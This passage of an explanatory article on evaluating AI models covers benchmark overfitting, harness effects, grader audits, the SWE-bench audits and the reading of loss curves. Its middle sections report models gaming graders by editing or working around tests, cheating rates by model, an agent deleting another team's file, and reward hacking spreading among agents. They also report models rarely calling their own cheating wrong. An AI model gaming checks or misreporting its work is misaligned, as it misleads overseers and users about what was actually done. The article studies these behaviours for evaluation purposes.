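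The drops are therefore probably real, but the altered tasks may be harder because an extra requirement gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the changes made 18% of otherwise successful attempts fail, regardless of how the model was trained. DeepSeek's model would then score 62.2% and Kimi's 68.7%, very close to the actual results. So the figures are compatible with no overfitting, and also with both developers having overfitted to a similar degree.

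The best control would be to write new tasks of the same kind, keep them private, and alter them in the same ways. In this invented example, the changes lower scores by 16 points on the published tasks but by only 6 on the private ones, which no model could have practised. Familiarity with the published tasks therefore explains about 10 points of the drop.

| Invented example | Original version | Altered version | Drop |
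|---|---|---|---|
| Published tasks | 84 | 68 | 16 |
| New, private tasks | 76 | 70 | 6 |

Another control is to give engineers who know neither version of a task one of the two, chosen at random, and compare how often they succeed on each. The check that Dan and colleagues used takes less work, but it shows only that a person can solve the revised task, not that the task is as easy as before. A model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared would be a cheaper control, as long as it can solve some of the original tasks. *RealSWE* could not use DeepSWE because only 19 DeepSWE tasks were suitable, and the best of the four models considered solved none of those 19 as originally written.

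Comparing more models also helps. Cognition made version 2.0 of its FrontierCode benchmark harder, with larger tasks and stricter grading, but some models' scores fell far more than others'.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
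| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

A uniform increase in difficulty can't easily explain why SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Its developer may have trained it too narrowly on tasks like those in the old version, or the new version may require abilities that the old one barely tested. In either case, the old scores poorly predicted how these models would handle larger jobs.

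### The same model in another harness or interface

The harness can change a score as much as the tasks do. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on the organization's ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles. That run used a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, the model scored 70.3%. Both figures are valid. The higher one shows what the model can do with support designed for it, and a customer who can't provide similar support should give more weight to the lower one.

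Less visible details matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the computing resources available to an agent could shift its score by more than the few points that often separate the top models. Developers often don't report such details. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses a week in which four companies released models. The published figures suggested Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. However, they came with too little information about harnesses and prompts for a fair comparison.

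Even simple questions can get different answers in different products. Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets software send it requests directly, while most people use a chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through both the API and the chatbot to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks and asked every question five times, with memory and personalization switched off.

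Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbot. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Some rankings also changed. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but in the chatbot Haiku was slightly ahead, 89.0% to 88.3%. Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and chatbot rankings was only 0.52. It was much higher where the systems' scores were far apart, so a large lead is more likely to remain when the interface changes.

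Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbot's behaviour through the API. Adding the hidden instructions that chatbots are thought to use made the answers about as inconsistent as the chatbot's, but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning rarely did. The cause remains unknown, though the companies may have been running slightly different models in the chatbot and the API. The study used standard test questions and models from the first half of 2026, so the gap could be larger or smaller for current models in ordinary conversations. An organization that will use a chatbot should test it directly rather than rely on API results.

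### Auditing the environment

An environment audit measures how far the test differs from the work and how much each difference costs. It starts with 50 real tasks, drawn at random from the organization's records, and 50 drawn at random from the benchmark. Two people who know the work go through all 100 separately and record the same features for each, then settle any disagreements. The results might look like this:

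| Feature (invented example) | Real tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger could finish from the instructions alone | 14 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Some files conflict or are out of date | 31 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| The user changes something midway | 22 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Someone will build on the result later | 38 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| The task has a clear end point | 17 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| The task involves a spreadsheet | 24 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

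With 50 tasks in each group, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could be chance, so the spreadsheet row is no cause for concern. The other five differences are large enough to matter. The audit should also record the harness, including the tools, time limit and any standing instructions. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out that public coding tests usually lack a company's own libraries, coding conventions and installed extensions.

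Next, the evaluator adds one missing feature of the real work to the test tasks and runs the model again, changing nothing else. For example, to make the instructions incomplete, the evaluator can remove a few requirements and have a simulated user reveal them only if the agent asks. Before this run, a colleague should attempt each altered task under the same conditions to make sure it is still possible.

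Suppose the model passes 40 of the 50 original tasks and 31 of the altered ones, failing 11 that it had passed and passing 2 that it had failed. The drop is 18 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 31. That is enough to show that incomplete instructions are a problem for this model, but not to measure the problem precisely. Several attempts per task would narrow the interval somewhat. Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten scenarios, which is reasonable for a first look but would reveal only very large differences.

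After adding the features one at a time, the evaluator should add them all at once, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. An agent might cope with conflicting files only when the user is helpful, for example. The last run should use the same harness and interface as the real work. If the model passes 80% of the original test tasks, 55% of the fully altered ones, and 50% of real tasks, the environment probably accounts for most of the gap between the original test and real tasks. The remaining 5 points could come from chance, features the audit missed, or grader errors.

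A developer can use the results to build better training environments, starting with the features that lowered scores the most. It should set aside at least half of the altered tasks and not show them to the people designing the new environments. It can later use those tasks to check whether the model has learned to handle incomplete instructions in general or only the ones it practised on.

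## Checking whether the grader rewards the right thing

Even in a realistic environment, a score is misleading if the grader accepts bad work or rejects good work. Auditors have found both errors in many well-known benchmarks. False passes become more common when a developer trains a model against the grader.

### How each kind of grader goes wrong

The simplest graders compare the model's answer with a stored one. A grader that requires an exact match will mark 0.5 wrong if the stored answer is 1/2. A grader that only checks whether the reply contains the right answer will pass a model that lists every possibility, or one that writes "not Paris" when the answer is Paris.

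The usual grader for code is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results, so a program that breaks only on other inputs will pass. A correct program can also fail if the tests call a function by a name that the instructions never gave. Tests of agents that book tickets or edit records often compare the final state of the environment with an expected one. This comparison can pass an agent that did nothing useful and fail one that found an acceptable alternative.

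A language model can grade free text using a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. But it may accept a claim without checking it, or be misled by appearances, as the Remote Labor Index's AI judge was by a picture of a bathroom. It may also mark down a good answer that the rubric's author didn't foresee.

In human preference grading, people choose the answer they like better. They often don't check the facts, so a confident or flattering answer can beat a correct one that is blunt or badly formatted.

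### Correcting a score for grading errors

If an evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of error, a short calculation gives the true success rate. Let $t$ be the share of attempts that are good, $a$ the false-pass rate (the share of bad attempts that the grader accepts) and $b$ the false-fail rate (the share of good attempts that it rejects). The observed pass rate is

$$o = t(1-b) + (1-t)a,$$

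and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{o-a}{1-b-a}.$$

Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks, and the grader accepts 40% of bad attempts and rejects 5% of good ones. Then

$$t = \frac{0.80-0.40}{1-0.05-0.40} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

Of every 100 attempts, about 73 are good. The grader accepts 69 of those and 11 of the 27 bad ones, which makes 80.

The false-pass rate in this formula is 40%, but someone who reviewed the passes could easily use 14% instead, which is the share of passes that are bad (11 of 80). That would give a "corrected" score of about 81%, higher than the original.

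The result also depends on how well the evaluator knows the error rates. If the 40% comes from checking 100 bad attempts, the real figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 77% down to 67%. Grading errors also shrink the measured gaps between models. With these error rates, a true lead of 10 points shows up as 5.5.

### Why training changes the false-pass rate

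In reinforcement learning, a bad attempt that the grader accepts gets the same grade as a good one, so training makes both more likely. Bad attempts that the grader rejects become rarer, so a growing share of the remaining bad attempts are ones the grader can't catch. Earning a high grade without accomplishing the task is called reward hacking.

The following example is invented, and its grader never rejects good work.

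| Out of 100 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good, accepted | 60 | 65 |
| Bad, accepted | 4 | 30 |
| Bad, rejected | 36 | 5 |
| Observed score | 64% | 95% |
| False-pass rate | 10% | 86% |
| True rate, corrected with the old 10% | 60% | 94% |

The model's actual success rate rose by 5 points, but its score rose by 31 because the grader now accepts 30 of 35 bad attempts instead of 4 of 40. Correcting the new score with the old false-pass rate barely changes it, so evaluators have to measure that rate again for every model, including each new version of the same one.

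A model can exploit a grader without intending to deceive anyone. Reiter writes in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that machine-learning systems optimize the reward and do not distinguish between cheating and solving the problem in a useful way. When Barber and Denain interviewed people who build and buy training environments, the interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

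### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when announcing new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leakage as the reasons.

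OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the instructions did not mention. One task asked for a program to use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
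- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for functions that the instructions did not ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. This is still a lot, because the best published score was 80.9% and a model that solved tasks legitimately might have had little room to improve on it.

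The first evidence of leakage came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each of them reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task's text. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaked hints. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

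Leakage helps a model more when faulty tests require details that the task description leaves out, as in the SWE-Milestone tasks that Ding audited, because a model that remembers the original fix already knows those details. One model may therefore outscore another on such tasks because it has a better memory rather than because it programs better.

### SWE-bench Pro and its audits

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark. The most common problem was lenient tests. For example, one task was to let people register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another task, the tests came from a version of the project that still had a bug, so a correct solution would fail. The auditor relied heavily on Claude's analysis,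 which may have been wrong about some tasks, but anyone can check these two examples.

In July, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because the other 445 tasks did not get the closer review.

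By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the top model passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on whose count is right. At least 56 passes, and perhaps more than 100, were therefore on broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of them, but the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By their count, at least 36 passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as a missing requirement. The model may have used the surrounding code to guess what was missing, or it may have memorized the original solution.

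The way auditors choose tasks affects which errors they find. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. The random sample of SWE-bench Pro included many tests that were too lenient.

Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, also audited SWE-bench Pro and reported 8.5% false passes and 24% false fails. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* adds that roughly a third of all the verdicts reviewed were wrong. The two percentages add up to about a third, so they are probably shares of all attempts and can't be used directly in the correction formula. Datacurve also used a model to judge the attempts and stood to gain if SWE-bench Pro looked bad. Still, all the audits found faults in a large part of the benchmark.

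### Ten benchmarks and one checklist

The problem extends beyond coding tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the grader should accept an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven violated the first condition, seven violated the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

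| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes when the agent should refuse a request | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not their layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Replies with irrelevant extra answers, or none at all, can pass | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
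| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests. In 38% of the airline tasks, it should refuse, for example because the ticket can't be changed. The grader checks that the booking records are the same as before, so an agent that never replies passes these tasks. That agent would score 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

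Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. For one type of attack, its grader looked for a certain command in a log without checking that the command had run. Fixing this and a second fault lowered the measured success rate by as much as 33 points. These findings describe the benchmarks in 2025, and their makers may have fixed some of the faults since.

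### How often models exploit graders

In *ImpossibleBench*, an early measurement, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used tasks that no model could honestly pass. They altered the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions, for instance by making a test expect the wrong answer. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any model that passed had therefore violated the instructions, either by changing the tests or by writing code that worked around them.

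GPT-5 did this in 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and in 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it did so in only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong answer.

With looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, compared with 1% under the strict instructions. Letting it hand a SWE-bench task back to a person lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but a similar option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

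The experiment measured what the models did under pressure, when they could see and edit the tests, had up to ten tries, and had no honest way to pass. GPT-5's 76% result therefore doesn't mean that 76% of its passes on ordinary tasks were fake.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, which Reiter considered a worrying trend. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later reviewed models' behaviour in its hacking tests, it found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear relation to capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that how developers train a model matters more than how capable it is.

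In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports more of the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* and says Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
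| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

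The tracker's percentages can help show which models' passes need the closest checking, but they are not false-pass rates. Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a grader. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. A model can also cheat and still fail a task, or do bad work without cheating and still pass.

A model's false-pass rate can also change when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Measuring the false-pass rate with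 one agent working alone could therefore badly underestimate it for a team that shares its work.

### One grader for training and testing

A grader's errors are hardest to notice when the developer uses it for both training and testing. Suppose the grader in the invented example above also scores 500 held-out tasks. The trained model would get about 95% on those too, because the same kinds of bad attempts pass, so the standard check for overfitting would find no gap. A fresh test with the same grader would also give about 95%, and the model's reward would have risen steadily during training. None of these measurements would show that only 65% of the attempts are good. Someone can find the error only by judging the work in another way, as project maintainers did in METR's study.

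Using the same grader for training and benchmarking is often practical, because one environment can serve both purposes. Barber and Denain add that developers use environments to produce examples for a model to imitate. In that case, the developer trains the model directly on attempts that passed, so any attempt the grader passed by mistake becomes an example to imitate.

False fails also harm training. If the tests reject correct solutions for using the wrong function name, the model learns to guess the names that the tests' author would have chosen. Guessing names is of little use to anyone fixing a real bug, but it will raise the model's score on other benchmarks with the same kind of tests.

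### Auditing a grader

The easiest check is to grade attempts whose quality is already known. The auditor submits an empty reply, an agent that does nothing, a list of every possible answer, and correct solutions with a deliberate mistake added. The grader should fail all of these and pass both the reference solution and correct solutions that take a different approach. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking into odd patterns, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

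If 60 known-bad attempts all fail, the false-pass rate for attempts of that kind could still be as high as 5%. A trained model may also find tricks that the auditor didn't think of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses part of this problem by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This removes the need for a judge, but it doesn't catch shortcuts that nobody planted.

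Testing for false fails takes more effort, because someone has to write a correct solution that the grader might reject. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) used AI agents to do this for SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks for training. When a test seemed too strict, an agent wrote a solution that followed the instructions but differed in the suspect detail, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected it. Models still decided whether the alternative was reasonable. The usual repair was to add the missing requirement to the instructions, but only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the checks that followed.

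Next, people who know the work should review a random sample of the model's passes and fails without seeing the grader's verdicts. If $u$ is the share of passes that they consider bad and $v$ the share of fails that they consider good, the true success rate is

$$t = o(1-u) + (1-o)v.$$

Suppose the model passed 80% of 500 tasks, and reviewers find that 14 of 100 passes should have been fails and 18 of 100 fails should have been passes. The corrected pass rate is an estimated 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.18, or about 72%, with a margin of roughly 6 points. This version of the correction uses the shares of passes and fails that were graded wrongly, which reviewers can measure directly, but it has to be repeated for each model.

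The reviewers should also read the record of what the agent did, since the finished work may look fine even if the agent cheated. Asking the model is no substitute, because in AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AI monitors help but still miss many cases. The monitors Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. The US standards agency NIST searched old benchmark records for cheating and had people confirm every successful case it reported. This removes false alarms, but the search may still have missed some cases.

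The developer should keep a second grader out of training, preferably one that works differently, such as a panel of experts if the first is a set of tests. The developer also shouldn't use the second grader to choose between versions, because repeated use would be a form of test reuse. If a new version gains 10 points with the first grader but only 2 with the second, reviewers should look closely at the attempts on which the graders disagree.

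Finally, the developer should publish the audit. The audit trail Ganhotra proposes would also list the unstated requirements in the tests and give a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Companies' internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test without saying what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. A company could publish its error rates without revealing the tasks. For public benchmarks, Ganhotra also wants the verdict on each task to be published. OpenAI did not release these verdicts for either of its audits, so other developers can't rescore their models on only the tasks it judged sound.

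## Telling fit to the test from fit to the world in a loss curve

Cross-entropy loss needs no grader, because it compares a model's predictions with text that already exists. A developer can calculate it with little compute throughout training and plot it as a curve. But a model can get better at predicting one collection of text without getting better at the work people give it.

### What the loss measures

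Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word, given the words before it, and averages the results. With invented probabilities, it looks like this:

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
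|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.53 |

Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. Suppose that after "I really like", people write "chocolate" 50% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "tea" 20%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.03 on the next word, which is the entropy of the data. A model that gives 70%, 20% and 10% instead has a loss of 1.12. The extra 0.09 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data.

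The same split works for any dataset. If $p$ stands for the probabilities in the data and $q$ for the model's, then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\ln q(w)}_{\text{loss}} = \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{divergence of the model}}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model matches the data exactly. The entropy is a property of the data alone, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, so training can't reduce it. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) call the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss. They estimated the irreducible loss for images by training larger and larger models and working out where the loss would level off, but they could not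 get a meaningful estimate for language. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) adds that we can't tell from the loss on a word how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's error.

A loss value means little by itself. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 models predicted newly published text, reported as the size to which each model could compress it. Gemma-4-31B could compress C++ code to 3.2% of its original size, but English fiction only to 9.2%. Code is more repetitive than fiction, so this difference doesn't show that the model is better at writing code than fiction.

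Changes in loss are easier to interpret because the entropy of a fixed dataset is constant. If the loss falls by 0.1 between two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), the divergence has also fallen by 0.1.

Loss measures how well a model fits one particular dataset, and it can be very different on another dataset about the same subject. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured loss separately on 546 kinds of text. One model, trained only on filtered web pages, had a loss of about 12.9 on one collection of academic papers and 2.6 on another that partly overlapped with it. The collections differed in how their papers had been processed, and the first contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to format equations. Neither figure is a good measure of how much science the model knows.

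The choice of text can also change which model looks better. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base predicted mathematics papers slightly better than Gemma-4-31B did, but predicted fiction worse. For that reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different datasets using benchmark scores rather than loss on any one fixed dataset, although the scores were noisier. The curve OpenAI published in November 2026 measures prediction of held-out code, so it is direct evidence only about code of that kind.

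### How test loss can fall while loss in use rises

Suppose routine cases make up 90% of a model's test but only 60% of its real use, and rare cases make up the rest. Further training improves the model on routine cases and makes it worse on rare ones.

| Invented example | Share of test | Share of real use | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 90% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
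| Rare cases | 10% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The test loss falls by about a third:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2.0 = 0.65 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 2.6 = 0.44$$

With the shares from real use, the loss rises:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2.0 = 1.10 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 2.6 = 1.16$$

The test loss fell here without leakage or memorization. It would also fall on a held-out sample from the same source, because 90% of those cases would be routine too. If rare cases make up a share $r$ of the work, the overall loss changes by $-0.3(1-r) + 0.6r$. The training therefore helps anyone whose work contains less than one third rare cases and harms anyone whose work contains more.

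A developer who knows the mix of cases in use can calculate the second line without collecting new text, by measuring the loss for each group of cases and weighting each group by its share of that mix. This assumes that a routine case in the test is like a routine case in use. If it isn't, the developer needs a sample of text from actual use.

Some evidence suggests that real training involves trade-offs like this. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss on individual tokens as they trained small language models. Early in training, the average loss began to fall much more slowly, mainly because deterioration on some tokens cancelled improvements on others. The share of change that cancelled out rose from about 50% to 95%. At 95%, improvements made up about 52.5% of the total change and deteriorations 47.5%,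 so the average still improved.

Those models had at most 472 million parameters, and the study does not show that the cases that got worse were rare or important. The problem was also smaller in larger models. Magnusson and colleagues found that bigger models and longer training reduced loss on nearly all their kinds of text. The exceptions came mostly from models trained only on web pages, whose loss on some kinds of text rose during training. So when average loss falls, it usually falls for most groups too, but a developer has to check the groups separately to know.

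### Plotting four curves

To find out what a falling loss means, a developer can score every checkpoint on four fixed samples of text:

- training data the model has already seen
- held-out data from the same source
- data created after the training cut-off
- text from real use, such as the replies, reports or code that people finally accepted as correct

Language models often see most of their training text only once, and the usual training log records the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it. The logged training loss therefore behaves like a held-out loss and won't show memorization. To detect memorization, the developer has to score a sample that the model has already trained on.

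The sample from real use should contain text that people wrote or corrected. If it consists of the model's own answers, the loss will be low simply because the model assigns high probability to text it generated.

All four samples should keep the same format and length limits throughout. Models usually predict later parts of a document better because they have more context, so shorter documents tend to have a higher loss. A developer comparing different models should measure loss per byte of text instead of per token, because models divide text into tokens differently. For example, a loss of 2.0 nats per token with 4 bytes per token is 0.72 bits per byte. A loss of 2.4 nats per token with 5 bytes per token is 0.69 bits per byte, which is better even though the loss per token is higher.

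Sampling error is usually manageable if the developer compares checkpoints on the same documents. Suppose the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 500 documents. The average change then has a standard error of about 0.009, so an average change of 0.05 is probably real, but one of 0.01 may be noise.

| Seen training data | Held-out, same source | Newer data | Real use | Usual explanation |
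|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Usually rises | Usually rises | Ordinary overfitting |
| Falls | Falls | Flat | Flat or rises | Leakage or dated training data |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Flat or rises | Mismatch between the data and the work |

Each pattern has at least one other possible explanation, so the developer needs a further check before changing anything.

**Held-out loss rises.** Instead of overfitting, the model may have become overconfident while still getting more answers right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$. If it is right in a share $a$ of cases, its loss is

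$$-a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. If further training makes it right 85% of the time but 99% confident, its loss rises to 0.70, because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work out whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, then tested its checkpoints on strings of 128 bits. The checkpoint with the best accuracy on the long strings had one of the worst losses, although loss and accuracy agreed well on strings of the length used in training. The task is artificial, but it suggests an easy check, which is to plot accuracy next to loss. The developer can also adjust the model's confidence on separate data and score it again. If the held-out loss then no longer rises,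 the problem was overconfidence, but if accuracy has fallen too, ordinary overfitting is the better explanation.

**Held-out loss falls but loss on newer data stays flat.** Copies of the held-out documents may have leaked into training, or the model may have learned facts and phrases that are going out of date. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) shows how hard it can be to tell these two causes apart. It compared two older Meta models, LLaMA and Llama-2, which predicted text from late 2017 to early 2020 about equally well. LLaMA became much worse on text from after its cut-off, while Llama-2, which had newer training data, declined only gradually. The paper treats this as evidence of contamination, but LLaMA would also have done worse on later text if it had never seen the older test documents and had simply learned from older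 writing.

To isolate the effect of dated training data, *Mind the Gap* (2021) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text and tested them on the same documents. In each pair, one model's training data stopped before the test period, and the other's included text from that period. The dated models did worse, and the gap grew as their training period moved further back.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used a similar method on three collections of web text, training a separate model on each year. They defined the excess loss of a model trained on year $s$ and tested on year $t$ as

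$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

Both losses on the right include the entropy of year $t$, so it cancels out, and unusually unpredictable text can't produce an excess by itself. Suppose a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 2.80 on 2020 text and 2.95 on 2025 text. A model trained in the same way on 2025 text has a loss of 2.90 on 2025 text. Of the 0.15 increase, 0.10 comes from the newer text being harder to predict and 0.05 from the older model's training data being out of date.

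Thomas and colleagues found that the excess grew steadily with the distance between the years, and that it was larger when a model had to predict later text than earlier text. Their models had only 411 million parameters, so the effect may differ in size for leading models. Some of the drift came from how the text was collected. The sharpest change was in 2017, when Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind all three collections, began to cover many more sites.

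To test for leakage, the developer can remove held-out documents that have close copies in the training data and plot the curve again. The developer can also measure the loss on older text that was never online, such as a company's archive from before the cut-off. If that loss falls along with the held-out loss, the model has learned about that period in general, and dated training data probably explain the flat curve for newer text. If it stays flat, leakage is more likely, although the archive might also just be a different kind of writing. The developer can fix dated data by training on more recent text, but leakage requires a clean held-out set.

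The newer sample's date also needs checking. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's effective cut-off often differs from the reported one. And a page published last week may quote an article from five years ago.

If loss falls on every sample except the one from real use, real use probably includes cases that the other samples lack, or the same cases in different proportions. But the curve could also be flat because the model already predicts this text about as well as possible, or because the sample leaves out something the writer had, such as an attachment.

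To find out whether the model could predict the sample better, the developer can train a copy of it briefly on half of the sample and score it on the other half. If the loss drops a lot, the text contained something the model could have learned but hadn't learned in its main training. If the loss hardly changes, the model was probably already close to the lowest loss it could reach, or the missing information isn't in the text. The developer should also check which tokens account for the drop, because learning the headings of a company's report template can lower the loss considerably without making the model's reports any better.

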